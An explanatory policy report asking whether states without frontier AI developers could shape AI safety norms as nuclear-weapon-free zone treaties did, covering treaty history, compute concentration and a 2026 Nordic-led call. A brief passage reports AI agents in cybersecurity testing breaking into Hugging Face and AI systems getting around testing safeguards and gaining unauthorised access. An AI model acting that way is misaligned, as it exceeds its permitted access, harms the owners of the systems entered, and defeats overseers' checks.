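# Can regions without frontier AI labs shape AI safety norms the way nuclear-weapon-free zone treaties did?

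## What nuclear-weapon-free zones are and who builds frontier AI

A nuclear-weapon-free zone is a region whose states have agreed by treaty to keep nuclear weapons off their territory. Five of these treaties are in force, the oldest dating from 1967. Together they cover Central Asia and most of the Southern Hemisphere. The states that made these treaties had no nuclear weapons, and they asked the states that did to respect the treaties' rules.

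Governments with no leading AI company within their borders are in a comparable position today. A few companies, nearly all American or Chinese, build the most capable AI models, and those models affect countries that had no say in their design. Whether those countries could influence AI safety the way the zone states tried to influence nuclear policy depends partly on what a zone treaty contains and partly on which countries count as outsiders to frontier AI.

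### The parts of a zone treaty

The UN General Assembly did not define nuclear-weapon-free zones until December 1975, eight years after the first treaty, when it passed resolution 3472 B by 82 votes to 10 with 36 abstentions. Under that definition, which the United Nations' *Overview of Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zones* reproduces, a group of states creates a zone by a treaty that defines the "total absence of nuclear weapons" from a delimited area and sets up an international system to verify it.

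Members of a nuclear-weapon-free zone may not acquire, possess, test or use nuclear weapons, and nobody may place them in the region. In *Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zones and Contemporary Arms Control*, Mendenhall (2020) compares the treaties and finds that all of them contain these core bans, while some of the later ones also cover nuclear waste or nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes.

A treaty also has to define the area it covers. All five cover their members' land, territorial waters and airspace, and three also cover wider areas of ocean. The Southeast Asian treaty, for instance, includes its members' continental shelves and exclusive economic zones, the waters where a coastal state controls fishing and minerals but other countries' ships may pass.

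Somebody then has to run the treaty and check that members comply. Samuel, Pirnavskaia and Hesse (2026) consulted officials from every zone for *The Geography of Nuclear Restraint in a Fragmenting Order* and found that these arrangements vary a lot. Latin America has a standing agency with its own organs and regular meetings, while Central Asia has no permanent body. The zones rely for the technical work on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which uses safeguards (accounting and inspections) to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

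States outside the region can sign separate agreements, called protocols, that accompany the treaty. Each zone has one for the nuclear powers, the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear-armed: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. A nuclear power that signs and then ratifies this protocol is legally bound to respect the zone, not to help any member break the ban, and not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against members. Diplomats call the last of these promises a negative security assurance. Some treaties have a further protocol for outside states that control territory in the region, as the Netherlands does in the Caribbean. The nuclear powers have accepted these protocols unevenly, and often with conditions.

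| Treaty | Region | Year of signature | Area | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tlatelolco | Latin America and the Caribbean | 1967 | Members' territory and ocean areas | OPANAL, a standing regional agency |
| Rarotonga | South Pacific | 1985 | Members' territory and ocean areas | Pacific Islands Forum |
| Bangkok | Southeast Asia | 1995 | Members' territory and ocean areas | A commission within ASEAN, the regional association |
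| Pelindaba | Africa | 1996 | Members' territory | AFCONE, the African Commission on Nuclear Energy |
| Central Asia (also Semipalatinsk) | Central Asia | 2006 | Members' territory | Yearly meetings of the parties |

According to Samuel and colleagues, 120 of the 195 widely recognised countries have excluded nuclear weapons in this way. Mongolia made a similar commitment on its own in a 1992 declaration, and the UN General Assembly recognised its status in 2000.

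The zones supplement the NPT, the 1968 global agreement under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to obtain them. Article VII of the NPT preserves the right of any group of states to conclude a regional ban. As Mendenhall points out, the NPT left the nuclear powers free to station their own weapons on an ally's soil, even in a region with no nuclear-armed state. Zone treaties prohibit such stationing, a difference that mattered a good deal during the Cold War.

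Who starts the process matters for the comparison with AI. Under guidelines the UN Disarmament Commission recommended in 1999, only states within a region should initiate a zone there, and they should consult the nuclear powers during negotiations so that those powers will sign later. The guidelines also protect peaceful uses of nuclear science. *Amplifying Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone Leadership* (Dean, Jaworek and Melamed, 2026) lists access to peaceful nuclear technology among the zones' main purposes, along with the chance to deal with the nuclear powers collectively. Fewer states would presumably have joined a treaty that required them to give up reactors and medical isotopes.

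Other treaties keep nuclear weapons out of Antarctica, outer space and the seabed, but they are weak precedents for states that lack the technology. The superpowers themselves began those negotiations to avoid an arms race in places where, according to Mendenhall, neither had yet invested much.

### Who builds frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, such as writing software and answering scientific questions. A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models. "Most capable" is hard to define in a statute, so legislators have instead used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For example, *California SB 53* (2025) sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run.

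Nearly all frontier AI development happens in the United States and China, and the United States leads. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, combines many test results into a single capability index. Every model at the frontier of that index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, and never by less than four. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a more recent comparison, from October 2026, that shows a similar gap in cyber skills. The best model with downloadable weights, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier.

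Other countries also train models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. The price of computing power is largely why most countries don't train frontier models. Anthropic, one of the leading American developers, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

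The hardware is also concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself, which leaves under a fifth for everyone else. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned an estimated 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025. Talent and access to investors surely matter too, but computing power would be the first obstacle for a newcomer in Brazil or Indonesia.

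### Which states count as outsiders

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful account of which states lack a frontier developer. It counts a jurisdiction as hosting none if, by published outside estimates of compute, no developer headquartered there had trained a general-purpose model at or above California's threshold of 10^26 operations by 30 July 2026. It calls such a jurisdiction an AI middle power if the jurisdiction also has some influence as a large market, a regional rule-maker or a participant in international negotiations. The sample consists of the European Union and nineteen others, including France, Japan, the United Kingdom, Kenya and Peru, which vary widely in wealth and size. In all twenty, regulators have no control over frontier developers while they train a model, the stage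 that determines what the model can do.

France and Canada are boundary cases. Each has a company that trains and releases general-purpose models, Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada, and Schwab and colleagues place both below the threshold on estimated compute. Mistral has since released a bigger model. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reported in October that the company had trained it for roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres. If each chip sustained about 10^15 operations a second, the run used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. France therefore probably still belongs with the outsiders, though a single run five times as large would reach the threshold.

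The United Kingdom is harder to classify than its place in the sample suggests. Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, has its headquarters in London, so a literal reading of the definition would make Britain a host. But Alphabet, Google's American parent company, owns DeepMind, and Epoch AI lists the Gemini models under both the United Kingdom and the United States. Counting Britain as a state without a frontier developer makes sense if the criterion is who controls the company, but less sense if it is legal authority over the company's operations, because British law applies to DeepMind's London staff and offices in a way that Kenyan law does not.

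China raises the opposite problem. Schwab and colleagues name China and the United States as the two places where developers build most of the leading models, but the compute figures for 2025 don't clearly put China there. Epoch AI estimates that Qwen3-Max, a large model that the Chinese company Alibaba released that September, took 1.5 × 10^25 operations to train, well under California's threshold. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, also a leading model, is under the threshold too, at 6.6 × 10^25. Epoch AI labels both figures speculative. The threshold is therefore a rough proxy. China counts as a host because of what its models can do, and an agreement on frontier AI that treated it as an outsider would be hard to take seriously.

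The NPT reserves the status of nuclear power for states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, so no later programme can change the list. By contrast, a single training run can change the membership of the AI group, and California's law requires officials to review its definitions every year. The states outside each group also differ. Britain and France would be among the states without frontier developers, but they are nuclear powers, and the protocols to the nuclear-weapon-free zone treaties were addressed to them.

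### Four things "shaping norms" could mean

AI safety commitments are mostly about severe harms. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks into malicious use, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons; malfunctions, including loss of human control over a model; and systemic risks, such as those to labour markets. California's law is narrower and targets incidents in which a frontier model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, by helping to make weapons of mass destruction, by committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

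For a group of states, "shaping norms" about such harms could mean at least four things, and a treaty can achieve one but not another.

A regional treaty can bind the region itself. The evidence for this is ratification records and members' later conduct, which are fairly easy to interpret. But members give up little by accepting a ban on something they never planned to do, so those that once had a real option to do it are more informative. The nuclear zones have some such members. Mendenhall names Brazil, Argentina, South Africa and Libya as states that had gone some way towards nuclear weapons. An AI treaty would bind its members' governments, companies and data centres, but their conduct may be a small part of the problem if the models come from abroad.

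A region can obtain commitments from outside powers. Nuclear-weapon-free zones do this through protocols, which can be judged by who signed, who ratified, and what each power excluded from its commitment. The AI counterpart would be an AI protocol, a hypothetical agreement in which AI powers or companies accept duties toward a group of states without frontier developers. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, but most such efforts remain voluntary, and a published framework does not by itself create an obligation to states such as Chile or Kenya.

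A regional treaty can set how compliance is checked. The nuclear-weapon-free zone treaties added regional bodies and complaint procedures to what the IAEA already did, which is an achievement even if no outside state ever signs anything. But as Mendenhall notes, no regional zone includes a mechanism for verifying what states outside it do. This limit matters more for AI than it did for nuclear weapons. The nuclear zones could work despite it because they banned weapons on their own soil, whereas most of what an inspector of frontier AI would want to see (the training runs, internal tests and unreleased models) is in another country.

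Finally, it can change what states elsewhere regard as acceptable. This is the most ambitious sense, and probably the one most people have in mind when they cite the zones as a model. Mendenhall argues that membership strengthens norms against possessing and using nuclear weapons well beyond the region, and that it raises the reputational cost of acquiring them. Some critics quoted in the same article call the zones "politically vacuous". The absence of new nuclear states doesn't show which view is right, because most countries without nuclear weapons don't want them anyway. Better evidence would be a government outside the zones giving up something it wanted, at least partly because the zones existed. For AI, the equivalent would be a government outside the regional agreement that came to regard some practice, such as releasing a powerful model without independent testing, as unacceptable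 because of the agreement.

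## Bringing a group of states together: from joint declaration to treaty in force

Latin American governments took a little under four years to go from a joint declaration to a signed treaty, and another 35 years to bring in every state in the region. An unusual clause about when the treaty took effect let them start without the latecomers. States without frontier developers have so far produced a declaration about frontier AI, which Finland and Norway launched at the United Nations in September 2026.

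### From the missile crisis to Tlatelolco

The idea of a Latin American zone predated the Cuban missile crisis, which made it urgent. *Common Security in Latin America* (Serrano, 1992) traces it to a Costa Rican plan of 1958, and NTI, an American non-profit that follows arms control, mentions other proposals that failed in the Organization of American States over the next two years. African governments made more progress at first. After France tested nuclear weapons in the Sahara in 1960, they called for an African zone, and the UN General Assembly endorsed the call in 1961. Brazil, the only Latin American state to support that resolution, suggested a similar zone for its own region.

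In October 1962, the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. The other governments of the region learned that one neighbour's decision to host a superpower's weapons could endanger them all. That autumn, Brazil, Bolivia, Chile and Ecuador submitted a draft resolution on a regional zone to the General Assembly. Cuba would agree only if the zone included Puerto Rico and the Panama Canal Zone and the United States gave up its bases in the region, including Guantánamo. The sponsors did not press for a vote.

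Mexico moved the project out of the UN. In March 1963 its president, Adolfo López Mateos, wrote to the presidents of the four sponsoring states, and on 29 April the five published a joint declaration. NTI gives much of the credit to Alfonso García Robles, then Mexico's ambassador to Brazil. The short declaration was not binding, but it showed what the eventual treaty would require and who was offering to be bound by it. The five presidents announced that they were ready to sign an agreement not to make, receive, store or test nuclear weapons, and they invited their neighbours to do the same.

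The General Assembly endorsed the initiative that November by 91 votes to none, with 15 abstentions, and left the negotiating to the region. A year later, a meeting in Mexico City set up a preparatory commission, chaired by García Robles, to draft the treaty. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, lists the main disputes as the zone's boundaries, the transit of nuclear weapons through it, and safeguards on peaceful nuclear work. The commission also sent delegates to sound out the nuclear powers.

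Brazil had done much to start the process, but after the army took power there in 1964, the new government was much less willing to give up its nuclear options, though it stayed in the talks. Cuba did not take part. The commission still approved a text on 12 February 1967, and 14 states signed it two days later in Tlatelolco, the district of Mexico City that gave the treaty its name. In December the General Assembly welcomed the treaty by 82 votes to none, with 28 abstentions. The United States voted in favour, according to Atomic Archive's *Latin America Nuclear Free Zone Treaty (1967)*.

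### A treaty that could start without everyone

The commission's members disagreed about when the treaty should become binding. Most, including Mexico, wanted it to take effect among the states that had ratified it, as is usual for treaties. Brazil and Argentina did not want to be bound until every relevant state was bound too.

Article 28 (Article 29 since a later amendment) accommodated both. Its first paragraph set four conditions for the treaty to enter into force:

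- every eligible state in the region had ratified it;
- every outside state with territory in the region had ratified the protocol on those territories;
- every nuclear-armed power had ratified the protocol on respecting the zone;
- the members had concluded safeguards agreements with the IAEA.

The second paragraph gave each signatory the right to waive any or all of these conditions for itself. FAS's *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America* describes this as a right to declare the treaty effective unilaterally. A government used this right by attaching a declaration to its ratification. Waiving all the conditions bound it immediately toward the other states that had done the same. A government could also ratify without waiving any, gaining whatever credit ratification brought while remaining legally unbound until the last condition was met.

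Mexico ratified with a full waiver in September 1967, but the treaty needed a second party to take effect. El Salvador became that party on 22 April 1968, the date Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung gives for entry into force. Wilson Center's *Latin America's Nuclear Weapon Free Zone* instead gives April 1969. That was when the number of states bound by the treaty reached eleven, which under its terms required them to set up OPANAL, the regional agency. By January 1989, the treaty was in force for 23 states, according to Atomic Archive.

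Brazil ratified in January 1968 without waiving any conditions, and Chile did the same in 1974. Argentina signed in 1967 but did not ratify for 26 years. The changes that eventually broke the deadlock came mostly from outside the treaty. Elected governments replaced the military ones, and Brazil and Argentina agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear facilities. The treaty's members helped by amending it in August 1992 so that only the IAEA, and no longer OPANAL, could carry out special inspections. Argentina ratified on 18 January 1994, with a waiver, and Chile waived its conditions the same day. Brazil followed on 30 May. Cuba signed in March 1995 and ratified on 23 October 2002, completing the zone.

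Regional disputes can keep willing states out of a treaty even when the disputes have nothing to do with its subject. Belize and Guyana were willing to join but could not at first, because the original text excluded territories that were the subject of certain disputes between a Latin American state and an outside power. Guatemala claimed Belize, and Venezuela claimed much of Guyana. The members had to amend the treaty in 1991 to let Belize and Guyana join.

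Without the waiver, the treaty would have bound nobody until 2002, when Cuba's ratification met the last of the four conditions. With it, the willing states had a working agency within about two years of signature and could ask outside powers to respect a zone that already existed. But for a quarter of a century the treaty did not bind Brazil and Argentina, the two states whose nuclear programmes worried their neighbours most. The waiver probably didn't persuade either state, but it meant they had an established treaty to join when their own politics changed.

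### How long the other zones took

None of the four later treaties copied the waiver. Their drafters set a fixed number of ratifications for entry into force: eight in the South Pacific, seven in Southeast Asia, 28 in Africa and all five states in Central Asia. They also dropped the requirement that outside powers ratify a protocol first, so no nuclear power could delay these treaties by refusing to sign.

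For each zone, the table shows how many years passed after the first joint call. The dates of entry into force come from Military Wiki's *Treaty of Tlatelolco*, with the earlier 1968 date added for Latin America.

| Treaty | First joint call | Signature | Entry into force | Full or present membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tlatelolco | 1963, five presidents | 1967 (4 years) | 1968 for two states, 1969 for eleven (5 to 6 years) | All 33 states in 2002 (39 years) |
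| Rarotonga | 1975, South Pacific governments | 1985 (10 years) | 1986 (11 years) | 13 members since 2000 (25 years) |
| Bangkok | 1971, ASEAN's neutrality declaration | 1995 (24 years) | 1997 (26 years) | All ten original signatories in 2001 (30 years) |
| Pelindaba | 1961, African states at the UN | 1996 (35 years) | 2009 (48 years) | More than 40 members, still incomplete |
| Central Asia | 1997, five presidents | 2006 (9 years) | 2009 (12 years) | All five states in 2009 (12 years) |

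Some of these figures depend on the starting point. ASEAN's 1971 declaration aimed to keep Southeast Asia neutral and only noted the trend toward nuclear-free zones. ASEAN's leaders explicitly called for a zone in 1987, and counting from then shortens the wait for a signed treaty from 24 years to eight.

Most of the delay came before signature, and drafting accounted for little of it. The South Pacific proposal lapsed after Australia and New Zealand both changed governments at the end of 1975. When a new Australian government revived it in 1983, a working group needed only about a year to write the treaty. African governments waited to negotiate a text until South Africa had given up its apartheid-era nuclear weapons programme. Ratification was slow only in Africa, where the treaty took 13 years from signature to enter into force, partly because getting approval from 28 parliaments or cabinets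 takes longer than getting it from seven.

Latin America reached a signed treaty fastest, and it was the only region where the process followed directly from a nuclear crisis on its own territory. One case isn't enough to show that the crisis explains the speed, but the slower regions had no comparable event to get their leaders' attention at the same time.

### The Rapacki Plan

Europe's attempt came before all of these and failed. In October 1957 Adam Rapacki, Poland's foreign minister, proposed to the General Assembly a zone covering Poland, Czechoslovakia, East Germany and West Germany. Under a more detailed memorandum of February 1958, no state in the zone would make or hold nuclear weapons. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France would keep their nuclear weapons out of the zone and promise not to use them against it, and inspectors would check compliance on the ground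 and from the air. The plan had nearly everything that Tlatelolco would have nine years later.

The Soviet Union backed the plan, but the United States rejected it in May 1958, and Britain and West Germany also opposed it. NATO planned to use nuclear weapons to offset the Soviet bloc's larger armies, and a ban in central Europe would have removed them from where it expected to need them. The plan also treated East Germany as a state like any other, which the West did not accept. Rapacki offered revised versions, including one that would have begun with a freeze and linked the later removal of nuclear weapons to cuts in conventional forces, but NATO accepted none of them.

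A waiver clause would not have saved the plan. Mexico and El Salvador benefited from a treaty between the two of them without losing anything. Poland, Czechoslovakia and East Germany could in theory have started without West Germany, but that would have disarmed only one side of a front line and required Moscow's agreement. The four states also did not form a political group. They were split between two military alliances, and a member of one had proposed restrictions that fell hardest on the other's strategy.

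Latin American governments also had a superpower nearby, but the United States did not depend on nuclear weapons stationed in Mexico or Chile. A group of outsiders seems much more likely to succeed when its powerful allies can do without what it prohibits.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026, in the opening week of the UN General Assembly, Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Finnish President Alexander Stubb published a one-page statement on AI. The text and signatures are in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). In the Call, the leaders address three groups:

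- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before a model's release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
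- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

Twenty-two people signed the Call, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Both the president and the prime minister signed for Finland. Press counts differ. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 21 countries plus the Commission, while *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) gives 22 countries. The first figure fits the original list if Finland counts twice, and the second fits if the Commission also counts as a country. The Finnish presidency's launch announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), gives 22 leaders from 20 countries. The Call remained open to others.

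Eleven of the countries are European: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. The rest are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Five of the 20 belong to nuclear-weapon-free zones, with at least one from each of the four later zones. No Latin American leader was on the list at launch.

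#### The incidents behind it

The signatories wrote that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They named no incident, but the description fits one from that July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, links the hack to the week's diplomacy. On the day the Call came out, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling" and pointed to the Hugging Face case. Company insiders had also given warnings in the weeks before. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reported on 16 September that Støre was in close contact with foreign colleagues about AI after an Anthropic researcher's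 public warning. Støre told the Norwegian news agency NTB that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products.

In both the Cuban missile crisis and the Hugging Face break-in, governments saw a danger they had not created and could not control, but the parallel is limited. The missile crisis brought the superpowers close to war, while the break-in was an intrusion into a company's computers. The missile crisis also had an obvious regional remedy, which was to keep foreign missiles out, but keeping AI agents out of Norway would not have protected Norwegian users of Hugging Face.

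#### Who was missing

The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed when Stanciuc wrote on 22 September. That day President Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre. A week later the White House published its own accord, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *AISN #83* as voluntary safety commitments signed by six American companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia.

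The absence of the United States and China is not a serious defect at this stage, since no nuclear power signed the five presidents' declaration in 1963 and nobody expected one to. The absence of Britain, France, Japan and India may matter more, because they are among the most technically capable of the states that might have joined, and so the nearest equivalents to Brazil and Argentina. France and Britain have at least continued their own diplomacy. France launched the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) that November. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said he wants to broker a global agreement while Britain holds the G20 presidency. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also covers AI security and international governance.

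When a Norwegian interviewer asked what an appeal like this changes, Torgeir Micaelsen, the country's digitalisation minister, said Norway has little choice but to use every diplomatic and political means it has, because a few companies in a few countries hold the research frontier (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026, *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*). His answer explains why a small state would start a process like this, but not what the next step is.

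In 1963 the next step was fairly clear, because the presidents had said they were ready to sign an agreement and had named its main duties. The signatories of the Call ask companies to accept testing, but ask UN members only to explore an institution. They don't offer to sign anything or say what they would do about a company that refused. If Norway and Finland wanted a second declaration to serve the same purpose as the 1963 one, it would have to commit its signatories to something, such as keeping untested frontier models out of public services.

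There is also no preparatory commission yet. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which Brookings calls the first AI forum to seat all 193 member states, meets again in New York in May 2027, but a body of that size includes every government that might want to slow the process. The Nordic and Baltic states are a smaller possible starting group. Norway will chair their digital cooperation in 2027 and has made frontier AI safety the main priority, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). All eight states except Sweden and Lithuania signed the Call. A group that size could draft a text and then invite Kenya, Singapore and others to revise it.

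### What regional organisations have agreed on AI

The regions that made the nuclear zones have also produced documents on AI, through some of the same organisations.

ASEAN's ministers endorsed a *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* in February 2024 and added a supplement on generative AI in 2025. Both are voluntary and mainly advise organisations that build or use AI systems in the region. In October 2025, ASEAN leaders agreed to set up a regional AI safety network. The network could in time give smaller members access to evaluators they cannot afford alone, but it has no power to require a company to submit a model.

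The African Union's Executive Council endorsed a *Continental AI Strategy* in July 2024. It encourages members to write national strategies, invest in data and computing, and manage AI's risks. In April 2025, African governments meeting in Kigali adopted an *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence*, which included plans for a $60 billion fund. Neither document creates legal duties. The African Union does have a binding treaty on a related subject, the Malabo Convention on cybersecurity and personal data. Leaders adopted it in 2014, and it entered into force in 2023, when 15 of the union's 55 members had ratified it. It covers some automated decisions about individuals but was not written for frontier models.

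About 20 Latin American and Caribbean governments signed the Santiago Declaration on ethical AI in October 2023 and began work on a regional council. A second meeting, in Montevideo a year later, added a roadmap. The declaration and roadmap are also political commitments.

None of the three regions has bound itself by these agreements, which are mostly about using AI well and getting a fair share of it. That is a sensible priority for governments whose citizens have little access to computing power, but it means a regional AI treaty would have to start almost from scratch on frontier safety. The European Union is the exception, because it can pass binding law for its members without negotiating a new treaty each time.

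Binding AI treaties are possible. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024, and states outside Europe can join. It needs only five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council members. But it gives states considerable room in how they apply it to private companies, which are the most important actors in frontier AI.

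### A region or a like-minded group

The signatories of the Call are a like-minded group, meaning that they share a policy aim but need not be neighbours. Every nuclear-weapon-free zone treaty, by contrast, joined states of a single region, for good reasons.

States worried most about their neighbours, so Argentina gained much more from knowing that Brazil had no bomb than from knowing the same about Kenya. Neighbours also had organisations and habits of negotiation to draw on. TRANSCEND's *Treaty of Tlatelolco* attributes much of the success in Latin America to the countries' common Iberian origin and diplomatic tradition. That may be part of the explanation, but it cannot be all of it, since Brazil, Argentina and Cuba shared the same heritage and stayed out of the treaty for decades, while African and Southeast Asian states reached agreement with much less in common.

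The case for grouping neighbouring states is weaker for AI. A model running on servers in Virginia is as available in Nairobi as in Oslo, and adding a Tanzanian ban to a Kenyan one does not make Kenya safer. A group needs enough customers that companies care about losing them, and enough expertise to test models. Customers and expertise are unevenly spread, but a like-minded group can choose members that have them. Germany and Canada have large markets, Singapore has technical skill, and Kenya and South Africa make it harder to dismiss the group as a European project. No single region on the list has all three advantages.

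Such groups can also move fast. Canada invited governments to negotiate a ban on anti-personnel landmines in October 1996, Norway hosted the final talks, and 122 states signed in December 1997. The treaty was in force by March 1999, without the United States, Russia or China. This was faster than any nuclear-weapon-free zone treaty. That speed matters if the panellists in Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* are right that governments have only 12 to 24 months to establish effective AI safety governance.

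The landmine treaty also shows that such a group can lose members. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they were leaving, because they feared Russia and wanted mines for defence. Three of those five signed the Call a year later. No state has withdrawn from a nuclear-weapon-free zone treaty, but this comparison makes the zones look somewhat more durable than they are, since few of their members have wanted nuclear weapons as much as Finland now wants mines. Still, the landmine withdrawals show that states can leave a treaty when they come to think they need what it prohibits.

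Eleven of the Call's 20 countries belong to NATO and rely on the United States for their defence. A treaty committing them to refuse American models for military use would put them in roughly West Germany's position in 1958. A treaty about testing models before hospitals and schools use them would do so to a lesser degree, if at all.

The waiver clause could help a mixed group like this one. An AI treaty could take effect only when the United States and China had accepted an AI protocol and every signatory had ratified, but let each state waive those conditions for itself. Norway, Kenya and Singapore could then begin at once, while Germany could ratify and wait. This would work well for duties that impose little burden and are useful even in a small group, such as sharing incident reports or pooling evaluators. A duty to exclude untested models would be a poor fit, because three early starters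 would lose access to those models while their neighbours kept it, and a company could ignore them without losing much business. A minimum number of members, or a minimum share of the world market, would be a better starting condition for that kind of duty.

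## Deciding what to prohibit and over what territory

Latin American governments defined a nuclear weapon in two sentences, then disagreed for more than twenty years about what the definition covered. Drafting an AI treaty would be harder because the drafters would first have to decide whether to ban certain methods of developing models, sites for developing them, types of model, or uses.

### What counts as a nuclear weapon

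Article 5 of Tlatelolco, as published by the IAEA, defines a nuclear weapon as a device that can release nuclear energy in an uncontrolled manner and has features "appropriate for use for warlike purposes". The definition excludes anything used only to carry or propel the device, if it can be separated from the device, so a member may own a missile with no nuclear warhead. According to Serrano, the five presidents had intended a broader ban, and their 1963 declaration also covered launching devices. This is unsurprising, since they issued it a few months after the Cuban missile crisis.

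The treaty's wording about warlike purposes caused the most trouble. In the 1960s, engineers in several countries hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions. Article 18 lets members carry out such explosions, even with devices similar to those in weapons, if they notify OPANAL and the IAEA in advance and keep to the rest of the treaty. Brazil wanted members to be free to build the devices themselves. The United States thought this would make the ban worthless. *Letter From the Under Secretary of State (Richardson)*, sent to the Pentagon in 1970, explains that the technology for a peaceful device was indistinguishable from the technology for a bomb.

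At American suggestion, the drafters added a paragraph that let members accept outside help with peaceful nuclear explosions. A country that wanted a canal could have a nuclear power do the blasting without owning a device itself. Mexico and most other members accepted that they could not build their own devices, but Brazil, Argentina and Nicaragua did not. Argentina and Brazil gave up their claim to that right only in 1991, in the agreement that set up their mutual inspections, on the ground that nobody could tell a peaceful device from a weapon.

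The later treaties avoided this argument. Rarotonga and Pelindaba both ban nuclear explosive devices, whatever their purpose (Pelindaba's full text is in Centre for International Law's *1996 African Nuclear Weapon Free Zone Treaty* (1996)). Pelindaba also covers partly assembled devices and bans research on them. It requires any member able to make such devices to declare that capability, then destroy the factories or convert them to peaceful use. This applied most obviously to South Africa, which had built six bombs and dismantled them.

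### Visiting ships and the edges of the zone

No zone treaty bans visits by foreign ships that carry nuclear weapons. One draft of the Latin American treaty would have forbidden members to permit the transport of nuclear weapons, and Argentina pressed for a ban on transit. But the United States had asked for free passage from the start, first through the Panama Canal, as Serrano records, and by 1966 throughout the hemisphere. The preparatory commission rejected Argentina's proposal and left each member to grant or refuse passage under international law.

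In April 1969 Mexico sent the United States a note asking for an assurance that it would not request port visits for ships carrying nuclear weapons. American naval vessels were making about 60 visits a year. According to Richardson, the two governments eventually agreed that the United States would leave the note unanswered and keep requesting visits as before, and that Mexico would approve them, so neither side had to state what the ships were carrying.

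The Pelindaba and Bangkok treaties explicitly give members the same freedom to allow port visits. A foreign power therefore may not keep nuclear weapons at a base in the zone, but it may bring them into port for a few days if the host agrees. This is a large exception, but it made the zones much easier for the American navy to accept.

The drafters also had to decide how far out to sea the ban went. Tlatelolco lets each member define its territory by its own legislation, and several members, including Ecuador and Peru, claimed seas 200 miles wide. The United States asked the drafters to delete the reference to national legislation. When they kept it, the United States signed the protocol with a statement that the treaty had no effect on territorial claims. Tlatelolco also has a much larger outer zone, extending most of the way across the Atlantic to West Africa. This zone was to apply only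 after all four of the treaty's original conditions were met, which took until 2002.

Southeast Asia's drafters went further on territory by including continental shelves and exclusive economic zones. The United Nations' *Treaty of Bangkok* lists this as one of two features that no other zone has. *CBMs in Southeast Asia* (Fitzpatrick, 2018) explains that China objected because it claims much of the South China Sea. The other nuclear powers worried about passage for their navies.

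### Dumped waste and nuclear submarines

Some regions added bans on harms they were already suffering or expected soon. Pacific islanders had lived with nuclear testing for decades, and around 1980 Japan was planning to dump low-level radioactive waste in the ocean. The Rarotonga treaty therefore bans both nuclear weapons and the dumping of radioactive waste at sea, and its zone is officially called the South Pacific Nuclear Free Zone rather than "Nuclear-Weapon-Free". The Pelindaba treaty forbids members to help anyone dump radioactive waste in Africa. Members of the Bangkok treaty may not dump it at sea or discharge it into the air, according to Centre for International Law's *1995 Treaty on the Southeast Asia Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone* (1995).

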